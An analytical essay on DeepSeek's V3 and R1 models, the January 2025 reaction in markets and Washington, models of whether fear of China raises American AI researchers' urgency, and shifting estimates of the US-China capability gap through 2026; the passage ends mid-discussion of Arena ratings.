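# DeepSeek, changing estimates of China's AI position, and whether fear of a rival moves AI researchers

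## DeepSeek's models and the reaction of January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company little known outside the field, released a model that seemed to match o1, one of the best models that the American company OpenAI then sold. A week later American investors, politicians and commentators were talking as though China had caught up. Analysts have since revised their estimates of the gap between the two countries many times, in both directions, and the American researchers who build AI have been working in the field throughout. This makes AI an unusually good case for testing whether people who build a technology work with more urgency, and become readier to work for their government, when they learn that a rival is closer than they had thought. It also allows a test of whether the urgency falls again when the next estimate puts the rival further behind.

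### V3 and R1

Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in 2023 as a side project. His main business was High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to make trading decisions. He had been buying thousands of Nvidia's AI chips since 2021, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, an overview from Stanford University. He hired mostly new graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities. In a July 2024 interview, he said that Chinese AI would not follow others forever. Mok thought it unlikely that the Chinese state had planned the company's rise.

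In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reported that V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 37 billion of them on any one token (a word or a piece of one). This design, a "mixture of experts", saves a great deal of computing by sending each token through only a few specialised parts of the network. Training took 2.788 million hours of chip time, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That figure was later repeated around the world, but it excluded earlier research and experiments, as the report stated. Outside estimates of the total cost were far higher.

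People who followed the field had less reason to be surprised. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, traced V3's mixture-of-experts design to a Google translation system of 2020 and to the Mixtral model of January 2024. DeepSeek published a paper on its own version of the design that same month.

R1, the model of 20 January, is a reasoning model: a language model that its developers have trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps, and to check and correct them, before it gives an answer. OpenAI had released the first version of o1, its own reasoning model, in September 2024. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), described how DeepSeek got there. They took the base version of V3 and gave it problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming.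 For each problem the model produced 16 attempts. A simple rule scored every attempt on whether the final answer was right and the format correct, with no attention to the reasoning in between. The training method then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (score of the attempt − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose that only correctness counts and that 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, then moves on to other problems. After 10,400 such steps, the model's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers had also grown much longer, and it had begun to review its own work in them,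 although nobody had given it examples of that. This first version's answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-argument. Guo and colleagues therefore added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training. The resulting model, R1, scored 79.8% on the same test.

### Why it surprised people

DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 performed "on par with OpenAI-o1" and released it under the MIT license, which allows commercial use. R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download and run its trained parameters, whereas customers could use o1 only through OpenAI's services. R1 was also about 27 times cheaper for both input and output. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1, VentureBeat reported, compared with $0.55 and $2.19 for R1.

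DeepSeek's prices were business news, but the story also became political because the United States had been trying since October 2022 to deny China advanced AI chips. The policy rests on the premise that training a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given date, takes enormous quantities of the best hardware. Nvidia responded to the first rules with the H800, a slowed version of its leading chip for the Chinese market, and Washington blocked its sale to China a year later. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Western companies used tens of thousands of chips for similar models, according to Jack Burnham's *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national-security institute in Washington. A week before R1 came out, the Biden administration had proposed further controls to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through third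 countries.

Many commentators concluded too quickly in late January that either the export controls had failed or chips mattered less than nearly everyone had assumed. Mok pointed out that DeepSeek had got its H800s before the loophole closed, that export controls have an effect only after a delay, and that the company itself named a shortage of computing power as its main constraint. Burnham used the same facts to argue for tighter controls.

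### The last week of January

The days went as follows.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration |
| 21 January | Trump announces Stargate, a privately funded $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure |
| 26 January | The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posts that R1 is "AI's Sputnik moment" |
| 27 January | American technology shares fall; Trump and Senator Chuck Schumer comment on DeepSeek |
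| 28 January | Nvidia's shares recover by about 9% |

Meanwhile DeepSeek's free chatbot app had climbed to first place in Apple's American App Store, ahead of OpenAI's ChatGPT. It also ranked first in 51 other countries.

The label came from Andreessen, who co-founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Hetzner (2025) reported it in *Fortune* the next morning, in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*. The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit in 1957, before the United States had launched one. The comparison implies a shock that should send talent and money into a national effort, as Americans remember happening after 1957. Some analysts rejected the comparison, but people kept using it.

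On Monday 27 January, a fall in technology shares took more than $1 trillion off the value of American stocks, according to Meyer (2025). Nvidia closed down 16.86% and lost $589 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day, as Investing.com reported in *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Investors had bid up Nvidia because they expected AI companies to need ever more chips, and a good model that needed few of them threatened that expectation regardless of who built it. The loss therefore doesn't measure how much China frightened America, since a French R1 might have caused the same fall. Nvidia itself praised the model as an "excellent AI advancement".

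Trump spoke that evening to House Republicans in Florida. He told them DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call" for American industry, and DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025) led with that line. He also said it could be "very much a positive development", since American companies might now get the same results for less money. As quoted in NTD's *Trump Says China’s DeepSeek a ‘Wake-Up Call’ for US Tech Companies* (2025), he said the United States had "the greatest scientists in the world" and that Chinese leaders had told him so. Mok found the political response "rather subdued" compared with the market's, and Trump's remarks seem to support that.

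Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, sounded more worried. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a short floor speech the same day, he repeated the Sputnik label and warned that "if Congress does not lead the way, we are going to fall behind". This is urgency in the sense relevant here, which is how strongly a person believes that the work must go faster or that the country must stay ahead, as shown in words, survey answers or conduct. But the speech is poor evidence that DeepSeek caused the urgency. Schumer said that the announcement was "precisely why" he had made AI a priority in the previous Congress, which had ended before R1 existed. He used the news as a new argument for a position he already held. We can distinguish this from a change of mind only by knowing what the person said before.

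### What people believed about the gap

Schumer also spoke of "today's announcement", though R1 had been public for a week. The slip is understandable, because most of Washington had only just heard the news. Between 20 and 27 January, many more people had formed a view, but China's technical ability had not changed. Anyone could have downloaded and tested the model on the first day.

It is therefore useful to distinguish the measured gap from the perceived gap. The measured gap is the distance between the best American and the best Chinese models on an evaluation, in months or in score. The perceived gap is how large a person or group believes that distance to be. If fear of a rival drives people, they are responding to the perceived gap, and the measured gap matters only to the extent that they hear of it and believe it.

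DeepSeek had claimed that R1 was level with one American model, o1. Some readers almost immediately took this to mean that China was ahead or might soon be, although there had been no new test. Hetzner wrote on 27 January that China might be "on the cusp" of eclipsing the United States, and FDD, in the headline of its brief three days later, wrote that R1 had "reportedly" surpassed leading American models. Mok accepted that R1 matched o1 but noted that o1 Pro, a stronger version, still gave better answers.

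Much of the commentary also relied on the race narrative, in which the United States and China are competing for decisive AI and one of them will win. In that narrative, a product launch by a hedge fund's offshoot becomes a move by China. Burnham thought the release in Trump's first week looked like "a calculated move" to rattle American confidence, although Mok judged that the state probably had not planned DeepSeek's rise. The entrepreneur Neal Khosla went further than Burnham. In a post of 24 January that Hetzner's article reproduces, he called DeepSeek a "state psyop" and claimed that the company was faking its low costs to make American AI unprofitable. His claim implies that DeepSeek was less impressive than it looked, but he still took it as grounds for alarm. The race narrative can treat the low costs as a sign that China is catching up if they are real, or as economic warfare if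 they are faked, so belief in it will not change much when estimates of China's AI position do.

Aravind Srinivas, founder of the American AI company Perplexity, praised DeepSeek's engineering and told CNBC that the Chinese were innovating as well as copying. He had raised his estimate of Chinese ability, but he did not call for a national program in that remark.

### Why the episode bears on work for the state

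A national effort on the Sputnik model would need people as well as money, and a congressional commission had already proposed one. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. On 19 November 2024, its 12 members unanimously approved their *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The report's first recommendation was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commissioners defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains, which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

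Many scientists joined the original Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, because they feared that Germany would build one first. This is an example of threat-based motivation, which means working harder on a technology, or joining a state program to build it, for fear that an adversary will get it first. State service means work for a government body or on a government-funded program, as opposed to ordinary company or university work. An engineer at a private laboratory who works weekends for fear of China has a threat-based motive but has not entered state service.

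The Commission's recommendation lists two actions for its program, neither of which concerns recruiting scientists. Congress would give the executive branch multiyear authority and funds to contract with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that puts urgent defense orders ahead of others. The omission is odd, because the commissioners addressed staffing elsewhere in the same set of recommendations. They wanted more in-house experts for the office that enforces export controls, and a fellowship scheme to attract talent to it.

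Perhaps they thought that contracts would be enough, since researchers at a company that took the government's money could stay where they were and keep their salaries. But Congress cannot buy the researchers' consent when it pays for the company's computers. People who can build frontier models have other employers to choose from, and some may dislike secrecy or military customers. A program of this kind therefore relies partly on their believing that a Chinese victory would be worse. With contracts in place, that fear might matter less than it did in 1942, because it would only have to keep scientists from resigning or organising against the work, not bring them to a laboratory in the desert.

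DeepSeek cannot explain the recommendation, because the report was current as of 11 October 2024, two months before V3. The report found that the United States "currently leads the world" in developing AI models and was also ahead in total computing power, but the commissioners asked for a crash program anyway. They may have been responding to the trend, since they also wrote of China's "rapid advancements". But they also held that whichever country secured a lead in key technologies would "tip the balance of power in its favor", and on that view no lead is large enough to make slowing down safe.

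The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's grounds for concern have since widened. *Two Loops* (2026), a working-group paper published in March, repeats the AGI definition but focuses on open models in Chinese factories. Such models need less computing power to deploy, and every factory that uses one produces industrial data that can improve the next model. *Two Loops* argues that China could build an advantage this way even if controls on training chips succeed. Someone who accepts that argument would have a coherent reason to feel no less urgency even if the measured gap between the best models widened.

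## What fear of a rival predicts when the estimate changes

People who fear a rival should react when a new estimate puts that rival closer or further away, but they could react in several ways, each of which would look different in data. Suppose someone surveys the same American researchers three times. The researchers believe their country is 8 months ahead at the first survey, 3 months ahead at the second, and 8 months ahead again at the third. Each time, they rate out of 10 how strongly they feel American AI work must go faster. The table gives invented scores for four patterns.

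| Pattern | Lead of 8 months | Lead of 3 months | 8 months again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Ratchet | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed urgency | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Reversal | 7 | 4 | 7 |

Under tracking, urgency rises when the rival seems closer and falls when it seems further behind. In a ratchet, urgency rises on news that the rival is closer but does not fall when the rival drops back. Fixed urgency does not change with either kind of news. In a reversal, a closing gap makes people want an agreement with the rival more than they want speed, so their score for speed drops and their support for a deal rises. Measuring that support requires a separate question.

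Tracking and the ratchet predict the same scores until the third survey. Even a thorough record of the reaction in January 2025 doesn't distinguish them, because all the news that week raised estimates of China's position. Fixed urgency also describes people who aren't committed China hawks. A researcher who works on AI out of curiosity or for the salary, and so scores 2 every time, is equally unaffected by the estimates, and nobody would say that the race narrative motivates her.

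Alarming news about a rival can raise fear and effort more than reassuring news lowers them, even if nobody reasons badly. Newspapers give an alarming model release more space than a dull evaluation that puts China further behind, so many people may hear only about the release. Organisations also find it easier to start a program than to close one.

### A simple model of urgency

A rough model has two parts:

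urgency = probability that the rival gets there first × stakes

"There" is whatever finish line the person has in mind, usually AI powerful enough to decide the contest. The stakes are how much worse the person thinks things would be if the rival reached it first.

An estimate of today's gap doesn't settle who will win, because the lead can still grow or shrink. Suppose the final lead follows a bell curve centred on the current estimate, with a standard deviation of 6 months, so that it has about a two-in-three chance of ending up within 6 months of the estimate. The rival wins if the final lead is negative. With an estimated lead of 3 months, this happens if the final lead is more than half a standard deviation below the estimate, which has a probability of about 31%. With an estimated lead of 8 months, it has to be more than 1.33 standard deviations below, and the probability is about 9%.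 If the stakes are set at 100, urgency falls from 31 to 9, less than a third of its earlier level.

If the stakes rise from 100 to 340 over the same period, urgency at the 8-month lead is 9% of 340, or about 31, as before. Constant urgency therefore doesn't prove that someone has a closed mind, because they may have taken in both the good news about China and some bad news about AI.

Some people have a reason to raise their estimate of the stakes by a factor as large as 3.4. They expect AI to take over most AI research, after which any lead would keep growing and the country behind could never catch up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "dominance doctrine". On this view, even a lead of a few months might be decisive. A researcher who raises the probability she gives that scenario from 10% to 34% raises her estimate of the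 stakes 3.4-fold, even if her opinion of China hasn't changed.

The size of the fall also depends on assumptions that surveys rarely ask about:

| Assumption | Risk at a 3-month lead | Risk at an 8-month lead | Share of urgency left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 6 months | 31% | 9% | 30% |
| Standard deviation of 12 months | 40% | 25% | 63% |
| Standard deviation of 6 months, and any final lead under 6 months counts as failure | 69% | 37% | 53% |

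The second row describes someone who trusts the estimates less, and there are grounds for that. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI the way inspectors count planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. She should therefore react less to both good and bad news. If she doubts only the evaluations in which China does badly, her fear works like a ratchet, rising with bad news but not falling with good news.

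The third row describes someone who thinks finishing first isn't enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that America needs a healthy lead so that it can use part of that lead to make AI safe, so he would find a win by two weeks nearly as worrying as a loss.

### What race models add

Economists have mostly modelled how hard rivals work rather than how urgent they feel. In a patent race, firms spend on research until one of them gets the invention and its reward. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, studied races in which progress is uncertain and each side responds to the other. In their main model, the leader makes a greater effort than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap shrinks. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, got a similar result for a two-stage race, in which both firms step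 up their research if the follower catches up.

The bell-curve example roughly shows why. One more month of lead cuts the rival's chance of winning by 6.6 percentage points when the two sides are level, by 5.6 points when America is 3 months ahead, and by only 2.4 points when it is 8 months ahead. Extra work achieves most in a close race and less once a country has fallen well behind, which is when fear ought to be greatest. In the model of *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower competes only while it has some hope of becoming the favourite, and drops out if the leader can make sure of staying ahead. So someone convinced that China was far ahead might be more frightened but less motivated.

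Not every race model gives this result. In Harris and Vickers (1985), *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects it only in the first stage, if at all. A laboratory like that would show constant effort because the prize justified full effort even without a rival.

There is also some experimental evidence. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) paired players at random in a laboratory patent race and varied whether they started level or with one ahead. Average effort was highest among tied players. That supports tracking, but the players had complete information about the race, which nobody in AI has, and an anonymous opponent is a poor substitute for a feared foreign power.

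Applying any of this to AI also requires knowing who the competitor is. For an engineer at OpenAI, the nearest rival may well be Anthropic or Google. If her effort responds to the nearest rival, she will keep working long hours even if China falls two years behind, so those hours wouldn't be evidence that she fears China.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled what a race does to caution. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds another team's success. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If all the teams know one another's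 capabilities, the most capable team wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows:

safety of the leading team = lead in capability ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

At full enmity, a lead of 0.5 means a 50% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 means a 90% chance. With enmity at 0.5, the same leads give chances of 0% and 80%. The model doesn't convert these units into months, so it is useful for showing the direction of the effect. A closing gap makes the leader less careful, and enmity toward the rival makes this worse.

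Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities can also increase the danger. For two teams at full enmity, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and 67% if they know everybody's. A team that sees a rival just behind it cuts its precautions, while one that sees it has a wide lead can take more, so the effect of a published estimate on safety depends on the estimated gap.

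This gives the reversal pattern a rational basis. Winning a close race is worth less than winning an easy one if the winner has to abandon its precautions to win. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a broader case against racing. They argue that two assumptions that might lead the United States to race, that superintelligent AI would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival, also imply that a race would raise the risk of great-power war, of losing control of the AI and of damage to liberal democracy. But their argument supports agreement however far apart the rivals are. A reversal also requires people to think, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that the danger grows as the rival gets closer.

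Aschenbrenner expected the opposite. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he proposed offering China a deal once it was clear that the United States would "decisively win". For people who think like him, support for an agreement should rise when the US lead widens. A survey would need questions about both agreement and speed to tell the two groups apart.

### Why urgency might not move

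The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of why beliefs about an adversary last. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), he argued that decision-makers tend to fit new information to what they already believe. If they think a country is hostile, they may read a concession as a trick or a sign of weakness. Jervis did not regard this as simple stupidity, because scientists also keep a good theory when one result goes against it, and someone who dropped every belief at the first contrary report would never understand anything. But a person can do this for years without noticing how much contrary evidence has piled up. In AI, people can take a poor result for a Chinese model as evidence that the best Chinese models are secret.

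The logic of racing can produce the same constancy without any misperception. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the position they oppose as a table of payoffs to one country, in which only the order of the numbers matters:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

Racing gives a country a better outcome in both columns of the table, so it should race whatever its rival does. The size of the lead isn't in the table, so a person who thinks about the contest this way has no reason to relax on learning that the lead is 8 months instead of 3.

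Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the payoffs. They lower the value of a race between both countries from 2 to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because even the first country to get AGI might not be able to dominate the others. With these values, racing still never does worse than holding back, so their case against racing depends heavily on the claim that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, advocates of racing commonly assume that China would race anyway.

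Critics of the race narrative mainly dispute whether China is racing. Seven years before R1, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) treated both the narrative and an actual race as risks, with dangers including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report his finding that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment supports the view that China is racing to AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

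Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) add that neither country shows the level of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Washington has also repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which would be odd if it believed it was in a race for survival. The researchers see three dangers in starting such a race: the United States might lose, the contest might provoke a war, or both countries might lose control of the AI. They think China does not yet seem bent on racing but may feel compelled to if the American narrative takes hold.

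Belief in an AI race with China has also persisted while the race's supposed goal and the policies it justified have changed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article of May 2026, traces American fears of losing to China to 2017, when Beijing published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The race was a reason to keep American chips from China under President Biden, and became a reason to deregulate and to spread American technology as widely as possible under President Trump, even though several of his officials doubt that AGI is near. If the sense of a race can survive a change of goal from superintelligence to market share, an 8-month lead in model quality is unlikely to calm anyone. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), published the same month, argues that the supposed race is not a race and would not be worth running.

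This literature looks larger than it is. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 paper, and the *Transformer* article draws on a study he wrote with the article's author. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote the October 2026 paper with one other person. Several of the critics are thus building on one another's reading of the Chinese evidence, and they are arguing against racing as well as doing research. The other side has interests too, including those of companies that want contracts or lighter regulation. These interests explain why the narrative gets repeated but don't show that it is false.

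### The case for staying worried

Critics of the race rhetoric concede that it has some basis. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it reflects "real shifts in strategy", such as China's announced ambition to lead in AI. Transformer accepts that some people who warn about China have legitimate concerns. Its evidence that China isn't racing is mostly about the state. China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI, and Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. Chinese companies spend far less on AGI than American ones, but the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want to build it, and a company could do so even if the government never made it a goal.

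Even in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leading actor keep its advantage indefinitely (quoted by Amadori and colleagues). Anyone who agrees, and who thinks that point is getting closer, has reason to feel more urgency each year even if the gap stays the same. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of AI speeding up its own development are arguably already visible in the work of coding agents.

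Caution about a rival is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't automatically favour speed. Washington may make a permanent mistake if it underrates China and the dominance doctrine is right, or if it overrates China and builds an AI that nobody can control. Someone who considers only the first possibility will see a reason to hurry whatever the estimate of China's position.

The risk in the model also depends on what a researcher believes about China's intentions. If she thinks there is only a 50% chance that China is seriously trying, her 31% risk at a 3-month lead drops to about 15%, even though her view of the gap hasn't changed. Two people can therefore read the same evaluation, believe it equally, and reasonably feel very different levels of urgency, though a level that never changes would be harder to defend.

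### What a fair test needs

Surveys need to question the same people before and after the news. If a laboratory's recruits in 2025 worried more about China than the people they replaced, average urgency there would rise even if nobody changed their mind. Earlier statements also help show whether someone changed their mind, as with Schumer's speech about DeepSeek.

The estimates also have to be revised in both directions, preferably more than once, to distinguish someone whose stakes have risen from someone who ignores the estimates. In the worked example, a person's urgency stayed at 31 as the lead grew to 8 months because the stakes had risen to 340. If the lead shrinks to 3 months again, that person's urgency should jump to about 105, while someone who never responds to estimates will still be at 31. Rising stakes can easily explain one constant reading, but to explain several in a row,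 across large revisions both ways, the stakes would have to rise and fall by just the right amount each time.

Researchers running such a test must also ask what people believe about the gap. If an evaluation finds a wider gap and urgency stays the same, people may not have read the evaluation, or may have thought it was wrong. Neither would show that urgency is independent of the perceived gap. A good questionnaire would ask for the lead in months and how sure the person is of it, and would ask about speed and agreement separately. Timing also matters, because urgency can change the gap. If a scare makes American laboratories work harder and they pull ahead, a survey a year later will show high urgency alongside a wide lead, even though everyone responded sensibly.

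The hardest part is separating the effect of the estimated gap from the effects of everything else that changed. R1 came out in the same week as Trump's inauguration and the Stargate announcement, so a before-and-after comparison for January 2025 can't isolate the effect of the Chinese model. An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly splitting a group in half and showing each half a different estimate, say 3 months or 8 months, while politics and pay stay the same for both. It would still only measure survey answers. Government service is harder to test, since a researcher might refuse a defense job over the salary or her opinion of the president, then accept it a few years later without having learned anything new about China. Comparing applications for national-security posts with applications for other government jobs at similar pay would partly control for these factors.

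## Estimates of the gap from January 2025 to late 2026

To test whether urgency follows the gap, we need to know when and in which direction estimates of it changed. Between January 2025 and late 2026, analysts put China from a few weeks to about nine months behind, and sometimes published opposite findings within days of each other. Much of the disagreement arose because they measured different things.

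### What DeepSeek's models cost

The first correction was to DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure for V3, which was a notional rent for the chips used in one training run. The run would have taken about 57 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million of the 2.788 million chip-hours. The figure excludes salaries, the price of buying the chips and, as DeepSeek had said, earlier research.

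The figure was for V3, but people soon attached it to R1. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast script from late 2026, still does. R1's own cost came out in September 2025, when *Nature* published a version of the R1 paper in which Guo and colleagues put the training cost at $294,000, using 512 H800 chips. That covers only turning V3 into R1. The two runs together cost about $5.87 million, so "$6 million" is a fair figure for the final training of both models, but far too low for everything DeepSeek spent developing them.

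None of this made R1 a worse model, but it weakened the case that China's shortage of chips no longer mattered.

DeepSeek's price advantage also looked smaller on inspection, because a customer's bill depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price of each. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025 by NIST, the federal standards institute, reported tests by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government. One American model did similar work to DeepSeek's best for 35% less on average across 13 tests. The result had partly reversed by May 2026, when DeepSeek's new V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability, on five of seven tests.

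### The gap in months

The security-intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) estimated in May 2025 that Chinese models were three to six months behind. R1 fits that estimate reasonably well. DeepSeek released it four months after OpenAI released the first version of o1, so the lag was probably a few months even at the height of the January alarm.

The research institute Epoch AI has the longest consistent record. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day since 2023, it measures how long ago the best American model last scored no higher than the best Chinese model on that day, counting scores within one point as equal. In data through December 2025, the gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

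On 1 December 2025, the best Chinese score listed was 145.3, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The best American score had last been that low on 15 April, the day before OpenAI released o3, which scores 146.8, so the gap was seven and a half months. But a small error in a score can move the gap by months. The confidence interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, and the top of that range is above the score of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

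The calculated gap also grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops at once. So estimates made just after a big Chinese release tend to look better for China than those made just before it, even if neither country's rate of progress has changed.

In September 2025, CAISI evaluated three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST reported that the best American model won on almost all the benchmarks that measured performance. The difference was largest in software engineering and cyber, where that model solved over 20% more tasks. The evaluation didn't estimate the gap in months, but it was the first prominent official report after the DeepSeek shock to suggest that China was further behind.

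On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026) followed with its evaluation of V4 Pro and a number: about 8 months. It used a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions, and estimates everyone's ability and every question's difficulty together:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is 50%. CAISI converted ability to a scale on which 200 points multiply the odds of success by about three. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

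The individual results show how much depends on the choice of test.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software, held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles, held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

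A held-out test is one whose questions the evaluators keep from the public, so that developers can't easily train on them. V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 on the mathematics and science tests, but 16 or 17 points behind on the two held-out tests. One likely reason is that laboratories prepare for the public tests. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they trail on. American companies do this too. Such preparation can't explain all the results in the table, because V4 Pro also did badly on the cyber test, which wasn't one of the two held-out tests. CAISI built it from challenges on a platform run by Arizona State University. Some of the gap therefore seems to depend on the kind of work.

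CAISI read DeepSeek's own benchmark results as putting V4 Pro level with models about two months old. DeepSeek itself described a longer lag of 3 to 6 months. In early May, estimates for the same model therefore ranged from two to eight months.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It also cited an index from the private company Artificial Analysis that showed a roughly constant gap, whereas CAISI's chart showed a widening one. The suspicion of CAISI has some basis, since the commerce secretary had used the September evaluation to announce that American AI "dominates". Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, later complained that CAISI had stopped publishing some of its results on Chinese models.

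CAISI's report addresses some of this. Its staff fixed the benchmarks in advance, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that they were running the model properly. The puzzle test belongs to an independent foundation, the ARC Prize. But CAISI built PortBench itself and had not yet described it in detail, so outsiders can't repeat that part. The weighting is also open to argument. Each of five fields counted equally, and cyber and abstract reasoning had one test each, so two of V4 Pro's worst tests carried two-fifths of the weight. The best support for CAISI's 8-month estimate is that Epoch, which does not answer to a minister, had found an average gap of 7 months using a different method.

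Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a narrower gap on cyber tasks. It put V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, another Zhipu model, four to seven months behind the closed American frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported this in July 2026 without mentioning that it was about cyber tasks, so readers would have taken it to be about AI in general. Epoch AI also reported a shorter lag, averaging four months since January 2026, but it compared open-weight models with closed ones. This is close to comparing China with the US, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier is closed. But a good American open-weight model would narrow the gap between open and closed models without any progress in China.

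### What 2.7% and 3% mean

In spring 2026, Stanford's *AI Index 2026* reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% and that the performance gap had "effectively closed" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). The 2.7% is the difference between their scores on Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, and Dola-Seed 2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had 1,464.

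Arena's points work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead ÷ 400))

A 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model's answer in about 56 of 100 comparisons. That is a small lead, but 2.7% is a poor way to describe it because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, each prediction would stay the same, but the lead would become 1.6%.

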